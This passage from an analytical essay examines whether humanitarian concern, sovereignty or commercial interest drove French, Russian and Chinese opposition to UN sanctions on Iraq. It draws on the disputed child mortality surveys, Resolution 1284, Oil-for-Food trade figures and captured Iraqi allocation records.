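- By July a Russian and Chinese draft was competing with a British and Dutch one. The first required only monitoring, while the second provided for a stronger inspection body.

These plans went well beyond what the three governments had said in 1997. Lavrov had then wanted Iraq to get credit for the disarmament work it had finished, but he had accepted that the biological part was unfinished. In the 1999 drafts, the three governments in effect stopped insisting that Iraq fully account for its old weapons before the oil embargo ended, provided that it let monitors watch for new ones.

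France announced its plan less than four weeks after the bombing, as the opposition-to-force explanation would predict. But the old system had collapsed, and almost every government with a view on Iraq produced a plan that winter in response, so the timing is weak evidence that the bombing caused this change. Canada proposed a general assessment of Iraq's disarmament and humanitarian needs. The United States responded to the French plan by offering to remove the limit on how much oil Iraq could sell through the Oil-for-Food Programme, and insisted that this would not lift the sanctions.

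The American offer of unlimited oil sales would have paid for more food and medicine, but Iraq would still have had no control of the money, and foreign companies could not have started developing its oil fields. A government that cared only about civilian supplies should have found the offer attractive. France, Russia and China kept pressing for an end to the embargo, which fits the commercial and sovereignty explanations better than the humanitarian one. But someone who cared about civilians could reasonably have doubted that supplies alone would be enough, because Iraq needed a working economy as well as imported food.

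In May Britain and the Netherlands suggested letting foreign companies invest in Iraq's oil industry if Iraq gave inspectors unrestricted access. French and Russian oil companies had been waiting for much of this, but the offer did not persuade their governments. That complicates the commercial explanation, although commercial interest may still explain their response. Iraq had said in April that it would accept no more inspections until the Council lifted the sanctions, so the investment might never have happened, and a government that backed the plan would have annoyed Iraq for nothing.

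### Resolution 1284

By mid-June Britain was proposing to suspend the sanctions, and the Associated Press described the United States as the only permanent member opposing any suspension or lifting. Within a day or so the United States supported the British and Dutch plan. After that, the permanent members argued mainly about what Iraq had to do first and whether the relief would be permanent.

Six more months of talks produced no agreement, and on 17 December the Council adopted the British text by eleven votes to none. France, Russia, China and Malaysia abstained, according to MEES's *Security Council Passes Iraq Omnibus Resolution* (1999), a report in an oil industry newsletter.

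France, Russia and China had won several concessions. The Council replaced UNSCOM, as Russia had asked. The UN would employ the new agency's staff, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors. The Council also removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales immediately, whether or not Iraq let the inspectors in, and asked experts to report on possible foreign investment in the country's oil industry.

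France, Russia and China did not get the Council to agree to lift the sanctions. It offered only to suspend them for renewable periods of 120 days, and only after the inspectors had reported that Iraq had "cooperated in all respects" for an initial 120 days. France objected that this condition could be read in different ways, a reasonable worry after the long argument over paragraph 22 of Resolution 687.

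A government concerned mainly with supplies for civilians had good reason to vote for Resolution 1284, since the higher oil sales did not depend on anything Iraq did. A government concerned with sovereignty had reason not to, because outside control would continue under a condition that Washington could interpret. Creditors and oil companies would also have disliked the resolution, since companies are reluctant to commit billions of dollars to an oil field when permission to trade might expire in four months. The abstentions therefore count somewhat against the purely humanitarian explanation. They would be stronger evidence if France, Russia and China had tried to block the resolution, but they let it pass, so civilians still got the benefit.

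### How much weight the speeches can bear

The speeches show which reasons each government considered respectable, but not which ones motivated it. In the October 1997 debate, the closest anyone came to mentioning commercial interests was when Britain's ambassador, Sir John Weston, said he would regret it if a few members could not support the resolution "for whatever reasons of their own".

Some of the reasons were at least plausible to governments with much less at stake. Kenya, which had no claims on Iraq's oil fields or debts comparable to Russia's, abstained in October 1997 because the resolution did not reflect the balance of the inspectors' reports. Egypt listed the progress on missiles and chemical weapons and asked why the Council would not credit Iraq with any of it. A government could evidently share Russia's view of Iraq's compliance without having Russia's commercial interests,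 though that doesn't establish why Russia held it.

Russia mostly argued from Iraq's record and from law, France from the Council's unity and whether a text would work, and China from Iraq's sovereignty and a general dislike of sanctions. If all three had been covering for commercial interests, they might have settled on one convenient argument, but each made the kind of argument it made elsewhere in its diplomacy. This is weak support for taking the stated reasons seriously, because a foreign ministry that needed a pretext would probably also choose a familiar one.

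Of the reasons the three countries gave, civilian suffering changed most in prominence. None of them mentioned it when explaining their abstentions in October 1997, although two supporters of the resolution did. Poland regretted what the delay was doing to the Iraqi people, and Sweden held the Iraqi government responsible for the suffering. By December 1999 all three were talking about humanitarian needs. The subjects of the votes may explain the change. The 1997 resolution concerned the travel of a few officials, and Sweden pointed out that it would not affect innocent civilians, while the first vote of December 1999 was about the relief programme itself. The change therefore does not necessarily mean that the three took up the argument late, when it had become useful, and China, at least, had raised civilian suffering by 1995.

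Abstaining also carried very little risk, because each of the three could tell Baghdad that it had not supported the measure and tell Washington that it had not blocked it. In October 1997 any of them could have vetoed the threat of new sanctions without reducing Iraq's food supply, since the Oil-for-Food Programme was not at issue, but none did. Their reasons for opposing the sanctions were not strong enough in that debate for any of them to risk an open breach with the United States.

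## Surveys of civilian suffering and the timing of opposition

By December 1999 France, Russia and China were all citing the suffering of Iraqi civilians as a reason to change the sanctions. If that suffering caused their opposition, the opposition should have grown when conditions worsened, or at least when news of them spread. Checking this requires knowing how bad conditions were, which is harder than it seemed at the time because later research contradicted the best-known figures on child deaths.

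### From the Gulf War to the half-million figure

In August and September 1991 the International Study Team, a group of foreign researchers independent of the Iraqi government, surveyed about 9,000 households across Iraq. Most of the interviewers were Jordanian university students. *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (Spagat 2010) reports that the team found the death rate among children under five had tripled, from 43 per 1,000 live births in the five years before the war to 128 in the first eight months of 1991. That implied about 46,900 extra deaths. The same eight months included the bombing, two uprisings and the flight of many families, so the embargo accounted for an unknown part of the increase.

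Iraqis kept getting poorer for several more years. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in *Regime Finance and Procurement* (2004) that income per head fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995, when inflation reached 387 per cent. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) gives higher figures, about $3,500 and under $700, but also shows a fall of about four-fifths. By 1995 UN agencies in Iraq were reporting "pre-famine conditions", according to Human Rights Watch (2000).

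A team from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) studied food and health in Iraq from July to September 1995. Colin Rowat, a member of a Cambridge University group that campaigned against the sanctions, describes its work in *UN agency reports on the humanitarian situation in Iraq* (2000). The team found that government rations had prevented a catastrophe but supplied only about a third of the food energy available in the late 1980s. Of the 594 young children it measured in Baghdad, 28 per cent were stunted (much too short for their age), about twelve times the normal share. Interviews with 768 mothers suggested that child mortality had risen nearly fivefold since 1990.

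In December 1995 two members of the team, Sarah Zaidi and Mary Smith Fawzi, wrote in the medical journal *The Lancet* that 567,000 children had died because of the sanctions. They had applied the Baghdad death rate to the whole country and blamed the sanctions for the entire increase in deaths. The *New York Times* reported their letter under the headline "Iraq Sanctions Kill Children", according to LA Indymedia's *Assessing the Humanitarian Tragedy in Iraq* (2003). In May 1996 an interviewer on the television programme *60 Minutes* asked Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, about the figure. Albright did not dispute it and answered that "the price is worth it".

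Zaidi went back to Baghdad in 1996 to check the 1995 results. The Iraqi government had supplied all the interviewers in 1995, but this time each team also had a Jordanian interviewer and an international supervisor. They revisited about a third of the neighbourhoods and confirmed only nine of the deaths that mothers had apparently reported the year before. They could not confirm another 65. The new death rate was less than a fifth of the old one. In 1997, after a third visit, Zaidi wrote to *The Lancet* that the truth probably lay between the two results. She later told Spagat she guessed that some Iraqi interviewers had recorded deaths that never happened. Few people noticed her partial withdrawal, and people kept citing the original figure.

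### The UNICEF survey and its revision

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, organised a much larger and more careful survey between February and May 1999. Its interviewers asked each woman for the date of every birth and every child's death, and an independent panel of experts reviewed the procedures and found no problems. But the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers in the centre and south, as it had for the FAO, and the Kurdish authorities supplied those in the north, which Baghdad no longer controlled. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (Ali and Shah, 2000) presented the detailed results in *The Lancet*. Child mortality had more than doubled in the centre and south but had fallen slightly in the north.

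When UNICEF released its first results in August 1999, it said that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. This estimate included any deaths caused by the war and the uprisings as well as the embargo, but many people took it to be the number of children the sanctions had killed.

Researchers ran three more large surveys after the fall of Saddam Hussein. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares them with the earlier ones.

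| Survey | Sample | Interviewers | Child deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | About 9,000 households, whole country | Mostly Jordanian students | 43 before the war; 128 in January–August 1991 |
| FAO, 1995 | 768 mothers, Baghdad | Iraqi government staff | 41 in 1985–90; 198 in 1990–95 |
| UNICEF, 1999, centre and south | About 24,000 households | Iraqi government staff | 56 in 1984–89; 131 in 1994–99 |
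| UNICEF, 1999, Kurdish north | About 14,000 households | Staff from the Kurdish authorities | 80 in 1984–89; 72 in 1994–99 |
| Surveys of 2004, 2006 and 2011 | 21,000, 18,000 and 36,000 households, whole country | New Iraqi authorities, with UN or Norwegian help | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

The three later surveys show at most a slight rise in child deaths in 1991 and no lasting surge. In 2009 the UN revised its child mortality estimates for Iraq. It also raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for the early 2000s from 57 years to 70.

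Dyson and Cetorelli say it is beyond doubt that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the UNICEF survey. Nobody has shown exactly how, but they suggest it was done through either the interviews or the data entry. In 2007 three researchers who had worked on the UNICEF data replied that inventing births and deaths would have distorted the intervals between births, and they saw no such distortion. But the regional results point strongly to interference. Spagat compared the UNICEF figures with those of a survey done after the invasion. In the Kurdish north, where Baghdad had no control over the interviewers, the two were fairly close, at 68 and 78. In the centre and south, UNICEF's figure was 130 and the later survey's was 56.

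Iraqi children may have been harmed even if the half-million figure is wrong. A writer for ZNetwork noted that the 2006 survey found little or no improvement in child mortality over fifteen years, while Saudi Arabia's rate fell from 44 in 1991 to 26 in 1998. He calculated that if Iraq had kept pace, more than 100,000 fewer children would have died by 2002. That estimate also depends on a hypothetical, and it does not separate the effects of the embargo from those of the war. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that Iraq fell far behind its neighbours, but blame Saddam Hussein's rule as a whole and think the sanctions were a very small part of it. GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a campaign group's reply to them, recalls almost daily funeral processions for children. Spagat quotes an Iraqi doctor who said the authorities made hospitals store children's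 bodies so they could stage mass funerals.

### Why a government could believe the figure in 1999

Officials in Paris, Moscow or Beijing who read UNICEF's results in August 1999 had good reasons to trust them. The sample was large, the method was standard, and the death rate was close to what the independent International Study Team had found for 1991. That March, a panel of UN officials asked by the Security Council to study conditions in Iraq had called the gravity of the situation "indisputable". The panel knew of allegations that Iraq exaggerated for propaganda, but thought the evidence from different sources agreed.

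Tim Dyson, a demographer at the London School of Economics, believed the UNICEF figures for years. In *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006), he called the data fair and estimated that there were between 670,000 and 880,000 excess child deaths from 1991 to 2003. A UN working group had suggested in 2005 that Iraq might have tampered with the survey, and it put the excess at 45,000 to 68,000 for 1991 to 1996. Dyson considered that argument and disagreed. He changed his mind in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), which he co-wrote after two further surveys showed no sharp rise in child mortality. A diplomat could have honestly believed the UNICEF figures in 1999, since a specialist still believed them in 2006.

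Politicians on the other side also believed the figure. Tony Blair used it in 2010 to defend the invasion, telling the British inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40. The inquiry later found that British officials had warned in 2003 that the survey relied on the Iraqi government's help, but that nobody had passed the warning to Blair. Zaidi's retraction in 1997 was another public reason for caution. Few governments examine figures that support what they already want to do, but one that tested this figure could have found reasons to doubt it.

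### Whether opposition followed the suffering

The table sets the three governments' conduct beside conditions in Iraq and what the public knew of them.

| Period | Conditions | Public evidence | Conduct of the three governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | War damage; collapse of earnings | Two UN missions and the International Study Team report severe hardship | All three vote for Resolution 687 |
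| 1994–95 | Income per head reaches its lowest point | UN agencies warn of near-famine; *The Lancet* prints the 567,000 figure | France and Russia encourage Iraq to seek an end to sanctions; all three vote for Resolution 986 |
| 1996 | Chronic malnutrition at 32 per cent | *60 Minutes*; UNICEF reports 4,500 deaths of young children a month | France stops patrolling the no-fly zones |
| 1997–98 | Food and medicine arrive; the economy recovers | Reports of continuing malnutrition; a UN coordinator resigns | All three abstain on the threatened travel ban |
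| 1999 | Recovery continues; chronic malnutrition just over 20 per cent | UN panel in March; UNICEF survey in August | France and Russia propose ending the oil embargo; all three abstain on Resolution 1284 |

The humanitarian explanation fits the start of the opposition fairly well. France and Russia broke with Washington as the Iraqi economy approached its low point, although they were about three years late. Real earnings had already fallen by around 90 per cent in the first year of the embargo, according to *Sanctions Against Iraq*, a 1997 study by the human rights organisation CESR.

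The level of suffering does not explain the timing of opposition well in the later years. The three governments took their strongest steps in 1999, after the Oil-for-Food Programme had been delivering supplies for almost two years. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Finance and Procurement* puts Iraq's national output at $10.6 billion in 1996 and $33 billion in 2000. Citing UNICEF, it also reports that chronic malnutrition, which stunts growth, fell from 32 per cent in 1996 to just over 20 per cent in 1999. A 2000 FAO assessment found that people in the centre and south could again get about 2,500 calories a day. A government moved only by the level of suffering should have objected most in 1995 and less after 1997.

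Not everything improved, which weakens this test. The Iraq Survey Group itself thought the recovery mainly reached the leadership and the elite. A UN report of June 2000, which Rowat summarises, found little or no change in malnutrition among children under two since 1997. Power generation was still declining. The Red Cross warned in December 1999 that the Programme had not stopped the collapse of the health system or the decline in water supplies. A government might reasonably have accepted an emergency in 1995 because relief was on its way, then lost patience when that relief proved too small. The UN panel of March 1999 concluded that the Programme could not meet Iraq's needs even if it worked perfectly, because the country needed a working economy.

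Another reply is that governments react to publicity more than to suffering. Some evidence for this comes from the United States. A Times Higher Education review of Joy Gordon's history of the sanctions, *Invisible War* (2010), reports her finding that Washington made humanitarian concessions only as far as it needed to answer embarrassing news coverage or maintain support for the sanctions. France, with a free press, might have felt similar pressure, but China had much less to fear from its newspapers.

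However, the publicity does not match the timing of the opposition well. It was intense from December 1995 to October 1996, but France, Russia and China did not dissent in a Council vote until a year later, when they abstained over weapons inspections, not civilian suffering. The UNICEF survey came too late to start the push against the oil embargo, since France had published its plan seven months earlier and Russia had a draft resolution by May. The survey could have strengthened the opposition that autumn, and it probably helps explain why all three spoke of humanitarian needs in December. Iraq was also running its own publicity campaign, so news coverage was not a neutral measure of conditions.

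Two UN humanitarian coordinators added to the pressure by resigning in protest. Denis Halliday left in October 1998, after 34 years with the organisation, so that he could criticise the sanctions freely. His successor, Hans von Sponeck, resigned in February 2000. He said that UN headquarters and the 661 Committee had blocked his attempts to assess the condition of the whole population and had let him report only on how the Programme was working. He was especially worried about education and spoke of an "intellectual embargo". Global Policy Forum's *Criticism of the Sanctions* summarises a joint newspaper article from 2001 in which the two men asked why, if Baghdad was punishing its own people as Britain and the United States claimed, those people should be punished further.

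Neither Halliday nor von Sponeck had oil contracts or debts to protect, so their resignations show that a well-informed person could oppose the embargo for humanitarian reasons alone. The resignations cannot explain how the three governments' opposition began, because Halliday resigned a year after the abstentions of October 1997 and von Sponeck two months after the vote on Resolution 1284. Halliday left before the French and Russian proposals of January 1999, but four days of American and British bombing also preceded them and may have prompted them instead.

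The timing therefore suggests that civilian suffering was not enough on its own to cause the opposition, though it may have contributed. The timing does not show which other motive mattered more, because the disputes over inspections, the threat of American force and Iraq's trade with the three countries also all grew after 1996.

### Holds and Iraqi obstruction

The most serious humanitarian complaint against the United States and Britain concerned their conduct in the 661 Committee. Joy Gordon, a social ethicist at Loyola University Chicago, made the case in *Invisible War* (2010), using internal UN documents, confidential minutes and interviews with diplomats. She later wrote in MERIP that after the mid-1990s only the United States and Britain blocked or delayed humanitarian goods, and that the United States was responsible for 90 to 95 per cent of the holds. These holds kept out billions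 of dollars' worth of equipment for water treatment, electricity, farming and transport, often for months or years. The United States maintained some of them even after UN weapons inspectors had judged that the goods were not a security risk. It repeatedly blocked atropine, which surgeons need for general anaesthesia, because soldiers might inject it as an antidote to nerve gas.

UN reports from the time support much of this. As Rowat records, the UN Development Programme estimated in 1999 that Iraq could increase its electricity supply by half if Committee members released the equipment on hold. The Secretary-General reported in 2000 that holds had prevented the irrigation of half a million hectares. Without power, Iraq could not purify water or pump away sewage, and dirty water makes children ill even when they have enough to eat.

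American and British officials replied that Baghdad was obstructing relief, and Iraq's long refusal to sell oil for civilian supplies supported their claim. The doctor Spagat quotes said that hospitals received vaccines from the World Health Organization but were told not to use them until they had expired, and that television crews then came to film the results. This is one man's account, given to a journalist after the government had fallen.

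The evidence on medical supplies in general is less clear. The UN reported in February 1999 that Iraq had distributed less than half of what it had received, and the British government accused Baghdad of withholding the rest for propaganda. But the UN blamed poor transport, rigid administration and stockpiling in case of more bombing. According to Rowat, no UN report showed Iraq diverting Programme supplies.

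Washington and London also pointed to the Kurdish north, where the same sanctions applied but UNICEF had found falling child mortality. They concluded that the Iraqi government, not the embargo, was killing children further south. Critics answered that the north received more aid per person and had a more open border. In surveys done after 2003, the difference between the regions mostly disappears. The survey Spagat uses for comparison found that child mortality in the mid-1990s was higher in the north than in the rest of Iraq. The argument that Baghdad's neglect had caused the gap relied on the same false figures as the argument that sanctions had doubled child deaths.

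Without a surge in child deaths, Gordon's case is weaker as an explanation of a death toll. It is strongest on electricity, water and illness, where the UN documented specific losses. Both governments could have been obstructive at the same time. The Independent Inquiry Committee criticised the Council for leaving too much of the initiative to Iraq while keeping operational control in the 661 Committee, so that "no one was in charge". It also credited the Programme with reversing a serious food crisis.

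### What the three governments gave up for civilians

France, Russia and China had good humanitarian grounds for objecting to the holds. But they gave up nothing by objecting, and some of the blocked contracts belonged to their own exporters. Their motives would be clearer if they had given up something, such as trade, money or Iraqi goodwill, to help civilians, and it is hard to find a case in which they did.

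France, the Soviet Union and China had an early opportunity to press for more relief in September 1991, when the Secretary-General suggested letting Iraq sell enough oil to provide at least $2 billion for humanitarian needs. The Security Council instead limited total sales to $1.6 billion, and Iraq later refused those terms. Any of the three could have threatened a veto to bargain for the larger sum, but none vetoed the smaller one.

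In 2000 the Council cut the share of Iraq's oil money that went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait from 30 to 25 per cent. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Finance and Procurement* says that the Council acted at Moscow's insistence, and that the change was expected to free $275 million for Iraq in one six-month phase of the Programme. This was a real gain for relief, but the money came from funds for people waiting for compensation. Russian companies could also compete for the extra business.

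France, Russia and China came closest to risking their own interests for Iraqi civilians when they voted for Resolution 986 in April 1995. Iraq had refused the earlier offer, so they risked annoying Baghdad to get food and medicine to Iraqis. But the resolution also reopened Iraq as a market for their companies, so a government that cared only about exports would have had reason to vote the same way.

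## Trade figures, debts and captured Iraqi records

France, Russia and China gave up little for the sake of Iraqi civilians, and all three stood to make money from Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, two investigations tried to establish how much. The Iraq Survey Group relied mainly on captured files and interviews with detained officials. The Independent Inquiry Committee also obtained bank records, and it showed some of the files to the foreigners named in them. *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime*, by the committee's three members (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005), describes who bought Iraqi oil and who took a share of the money.

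### What Iraq was worth to each country

Russian companies contracted for about $19.3 billion of Iraqi oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme, some 30 per cent of the oil Iraq sold through it. French companies contracted for about $4.4 billion. The Chinese total was higher, at $4.9 billion, if one counts purchases by a Chinese state company's London subsidiary. Iraq also bought $34.5 billion of food, medicine and other civilian goods through the Programme, and it chose those suppliers, like its oil buyers, partly on political grounds.

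Volcker and colleagues found that companies based in the United States and elsewhere bought and financed a substantial volume of the oil that Russian companies had under contract. Russia's share of the sales therefore overstates how much of the business stayed in Russia.

Russia's claim for debt was more definite. In August 2000 Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, wrote to Kofi Annan that Iraq could not repay the more than $7.8 billion it owed Russia. He also put Russia's economic losses from the sanctions at over $22.7 billion. Ivanov had reason to choose large numbers because he was making a complaint. By his own estimate, trade between the two countries had been worth about $2 billion a year in the late 1980s, so his figure for losses equals roughly ten years of missing sales, and the missing profit would be much smaller. Still, the Russian government did not hide its financial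 grievance. Its ambassador had said nothing about money in the Council's debate of October 1997, but Ivanov raised the matter directly with Annan.

Undeveloped oil fields may have been worth more than either the debt or the trade, though they would pay off only in the future. In 1997 a Russian group led by Lukoil signed a contract to develop the second stage of the West Qurna field in southern Iraq, the deal that Brooks and Wohlforth value at some $12 billion. The China National Petroleum Corporation signed for the smaller al-Ahdab field, south-east of Baghdad, in the same year. Two French companies, Total and Elf, negotiated over the large Nahr Umar and Majnoon fields but never signed final contracts. None of these companies could do much work while the sanctions lasted. Russia and China had signed agreements to protect, but Iraq could still give the fields that the French companies wanted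 to someone else.

### Ending the sanctions or profiting from them

Creditors and oil investors needed the sanctions to end, but favoured buyers could profit while they lasted, because the UN's official price let them resell the oil for more than they paid. Without the sanctions, Iraq could have sold directly to large refiners, and the American and British companies it was shutting out might have returned. The Russian company ACTEC, the eighth-largest buyer of Iraqi oil, seems to have existed mainly to trade under the Programme and would probably have had little business in an open market.

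Some companies claimed a favoured nationality to benefit from the preference. Vitol, a Swiss-based trader, bought oil under the name "Vitol France", although no such company existed. According to Iraqi correspondence from October 1998, a French official complained to an Iraqi official in Paris that British and American companies were using French offices to win contracts meant for French ones. In response, Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan told Iraqi ministries to demand proof of where a company was registered. At least one part of the French administration therefore knew about the preference and wanted to keep it for French companies.

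Even so, people who profited from the Programme went on calling for an end to the sanctions. The Russian Communist Party had large allocations, and in the spring of 2000 its parliamentary group appealed to the 661 Committee to lift the "inhuman embargo". The head of an airline that flew between Moscow and Baghdad told the Iraqi oil minister that allocations would support his company's efforts to get the sanctions lifted, according to a letter whose signature he later disowned. These people may have been sincere, but they also ran little risk of losing their income, because the United States could keep the embargo in place whatever they said.

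A government that mainly wanted to protect trading profits would have had reason to defend the Programme and keep inspectors away from its companies' contracts. In 1999 France and Russia instead proposed ending the oil embargo, which would have opened the way to debt repayment and new oil fields. If they were acting for money, their proposals suited their interests as creditors and oil investors more than their interest in trading profits.

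### Turnover and profit

Russian buyers had to pay the official price into the UN account, so they earned only what a trader or refiner would pay them above that price. Iraq exported about 3.4 billion barrels under the Programme, according to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, so a 30 per cent share was roughly a billion barrels.

Recorded margins were small. In late 2001 a Lukoil subsidiary in Singapore passed some 3.7 million barrels to an oil trader, Bayoil, for 3 cents a barrel and earned $112,255. Iraq had allocated that oil to a Russian politician, so Lukoil was probably only one of several people taking a share. The Iraq Survey Group gives a higher range, of 10 to 35 cents a barrel, for people who sold their allocations to oil companies. On a billion barrels, the sums work out as follows:

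- A margin of 3 cents a barrel yields $30 million.
- A margin of 30 cents a barrel yields $300 million.

That averages $5 million to $50 million a year for all of Russia over the six years of the Programme. The higher total is less than 2 per cent of the $19.3 billion turnover and less than 4 per cent of the debt.

Russia could not have counted on collecting the whole debt. Iraq had borrowed heavily from other countries during its war with Iran, and by May 2004 the UN commission for victims of the invasion of Kuwait had awarded claims worth $48 billion. But even a tenth of the debt, $780 million, would have been more than twice the higher estimate of the trading profit, so the Russian state stood to gain more from getting the sanctions lifted.

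This calculation leaves out the profits on civilian goods, which are harder to estimate and could have been larger. It is also a poor guide to how much the trade mattered to people who had a large share of a small total. Companies collected about 107 million barrels of the oil that Iraq allocated to the Russian Communist Party. At the same margins, the profit on that oil comes to between $3 million and $32 million, which is trivial for Russia's public finances but useful to a political party.

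### How Iraq chose its customers

Iraq at first had no political plan for its oil. In late 1996 its oil minister, Amer Rashid, worried that buyers would stay away from a run-down industry and an untried UN scheme, and he was willing to sell to any company that could send a tanker. The first buyer was an American, Oscar Wyatt. Chevron, BP and Shell soon followed, along with Russian, French, Spanish and Turkish companies.

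By the second six-month phase of the Programme, in mid-1997, Iraq's leaders were steering oil towards countries they considered friendly. In mid-1998 they created a council of senior ministers, led by Ramadan, to decide who received what. Ramadan dealt with Russia, China and the Arab and Islamic countries, while Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz dealt with France and Italy. Saddam Hussein approved the final lists.

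The council stopped direct allocations to American, British and Japanese companies because their governments opposed lifting the sanctions. It favoured French, Russian and Chinese companies because their governments argued for lifting them and had permanent seats on the UN Security Council. In every phase from December 1997 to December 2000, Iraq's three largest allocations by country went to French, Russian and Chinese recipients. *Regime Strategic Intent*, another part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, describes the aim as linking other nations' interests with Iraq's own.

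The Russian government helped divide up Russia's share. At the start of each phase, its energy ministry usually sent Baghdad a list of Russian companies and the quantities they should buy. The Independent Inquiry Committee obtained one of these lists, from May 1999, signed by the minister and bearing the ministry's seal. When the oil company Tatneft asked Iraq directly for more oil in March 1999, an Iraqi deputy minister refused because the Russian ministry had not assigned it any. Iraqi officials said that Russia's ambassador in Baghdad met Aziz almost every week, and Russian officials said that their foreign ministry promoted Russian companies' interests.

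Russian officials told the committee that the energy ministry had nominated companies for contracts but had not distributed the oil among them. They described the May 1999 list as a "strictly internal interagency procedure" with no connection to the sanctions. They had a point, because the Programme let Iraq choose its buyers and did not forbid other governments from advising it. But the trade gave the Russian government valuable business to hand out at home, which it would have wanted to protect.

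French officials knew about the preference, but two companies, Total and SOCAP, made about three-quarters of French purchases, which left less for a ministry to share out. There is much less evidence on China. Volcker and colleagues examined Russian and French allocations at length but gave China no section of its own and named far fewer people there.

### Politicians on the allocation lists

Iraq also gave "special" allocations to politicians, former officials and campaigners who had supported its position. Many of them knew nothing about the oil trade. A recipient named a company to collect the oil, an established trader bought it for slightly more than the official price, and the recipient took a commission from the difference. The UN saw only the company's name on the contract.

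A former Iraqi official said that expressing support for Iraq was often enough to receive an allocation, and that recipients did not have to promise a particular favour. Rashid said that some recipients received larger allocations the more they campaigned against the sanctions. The table gives the best-documented Russian and French cases.

| Name in Iraqi records | Position | Barrels allocated | Response to the committee or in public |
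|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party of the Russian Federation | Its leader, Gennady Zyuganov, came second in the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000 | 125.1 million | Zyuganov did not reply |
| Vladimir Zhirinovsky | Leader of the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia | 73 million | Denied receiving any money |
| Party of Peace and Unity | Russian party with no seats in parliament | 55.5 million | Its leader said that her requests for oil had failed |
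| Alexander Voloshin | Chief of staff to the Russian president | 4.3 million | Denied any involvement and called a letter in his name a forgery |
| Charles Pasqua | Former French interior minister | 11 million | Denied knowing of any offer |
| Jean-Bernard Mérimée | French ambassador to the UN, 1991–95 | 6 million | Admitted to one allocation |

Few of these people could have decided how their country voted in the Security Council. Zyuganov led the president's main opponents, and the Party of Peace and Unity had no power. Pasqua and Mérimée had left the posts in which they had been useful to Iraq. Only Voloshin worked at the centre of government when Iraq recorded the allocation, and the evidence against him is the weakest. His known signatures did not resemble the one on the letter asking for oil, the Russian government said the letter's reference number did not exist, and the committee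 found no link between him and the company that collected the oil.

In the two French cases, the oil allocation came years after the help. Mérimée, then ambassador, argued in June 1995 that the Council should start lifting the embargo once the weapons inspectors gave a "green light". His name first appeared on an Iraqi allocation list in August 2001, when he was an adviser to Kofi Annan on European affairs. He told the committee that Aziz had offered him the oil as a personal gesture because he had been a "fair negotiator". He sold two million barrels and received $165,725, about 8 cents a barrel, in a Moroccan bank account.

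Pasqua had helped arrange Aziz's visit to Paris in 1993, when France and Iraq had no diplomatic relations. Iraq began allocating oil in Pasqua's name in 1999. His diplomatic adviser, Bernard Guillet, said that Aziz had offered the oil to thank Pasqua for what he had done for Iraq, and that Guillet had politely refused it. But the committee concluded that Guillet had arranged the sales and taken at least $234,000 in cash. According to an Iraqi memorandum, Guillet would not provide written authority from Pasqua because he feared a political scandal.

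A reward in 2001 could not have caused a speech that an ambassador gave in 1995, before the Programme had sold any oil. But it could have influenced a serving diplomat who saw what Iraq did for retired friends and expected the same treatment later. Neither investigation published evidence that an official changed a decision for that reason.

Some recipients used their government's position to ask for more oil. In October 1999 Serge Boidevaix, a retired French diplomat, wrote to Iraq's oil marketing organisation to request a larger allocation, and mentioned that France had proposed letting Iraq export oil without any limit. He was claiming credit for a proposal he had not necessarily influenced. It was also hardly a special French favour, since the United States had offered to remove the limit in January 1999.

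### What the files can prove

The captured Iraqi files are better evidence of what Baghdad wanted than of what foreigners agreed to. The Iraq Survey Group warned readers not to take its lists of names as proof of corruption. In many cases, according to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the documents and detainees did not confirm that a deal had gone through or that a foreign official had said "yes" to an Iraqi approach. The group had no direct evidence that the individuals and political organisations on the lists had received the proceeds.

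The lists also contained errors or ambiguities. In the group's summary of selected recipients, Zhirinovsky and companies linked to his party were allocated 53 million barrels but collected 79.8 million. Iraqi officials might have written down a famous name because a middleman claimed to represent that person. Detainees also had reasons to mislead, since many expected prosecution. *Regime Strategic Intent* notes that they tended to blame people who were dead or had escaped.

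The Independent Inquiry Committee could sometimes check the files against records Iraq had not made. Between May and September 1999, Bayoil transferred $1,681,885 to a company associated with one of its employees. Within days of each transfer, that company sent a similar amount to an account in Cyprus, with a reference to "Igor Lebedev", the name of Zhirinovsky's son. In 2002, Zhirinovsky offered to settle a debt over his oil contracts by giving Iraq a building in Moscow, and the committee obtained the Russian registration certificate recording the building's transfer from Lebedev to the Republic of Iraq. Zhirinovsky denied both the transaction and the income.

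With that kind of support, an entry on an Iraqi list is fairly strong evidence that a politician's circle made money, but it is still weak evidence about Russian foreign policy. Zhirinovsky opposed the sanctions throughout, and Iraqi officials said they chose him because they expected him to argue for their side.

### The surcharges and the French courts

In the autumn of 2000 Iraq began to demand a secret payment on each barrel of oil, outside the UN account. The surcharge started at 10 cents. Iraq then tried to raise it to 50 cents, which almost nobody would pay, and settled for 25 to 30 cents and later 15. It had collected $228.8 million by the time it abandoned the scheme in the autumn of 2002. It made much more from suppliers of civilian goods, who paid over $1.5 billion in kickbacks and often recovered the money by charging the UN account inflated prices.

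Most buyers paid the surcharges into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or took cash to Iraqi embassies. The embassy in Moscow received more than $52 million, and its staff flew the cash to Baghdad in diplomatic bags. Iraqi records link about $8.7 million in surcharges to Zarubezhneft, a Russian state company and the largest single buyer of Iraqi oil. Zarubezhneft said the figures had nothing to do with its activities and that it had fully respected the sanctions. Other Russian companies also denied paying, but they gave the committee no information that refuted the embassy's receipts.

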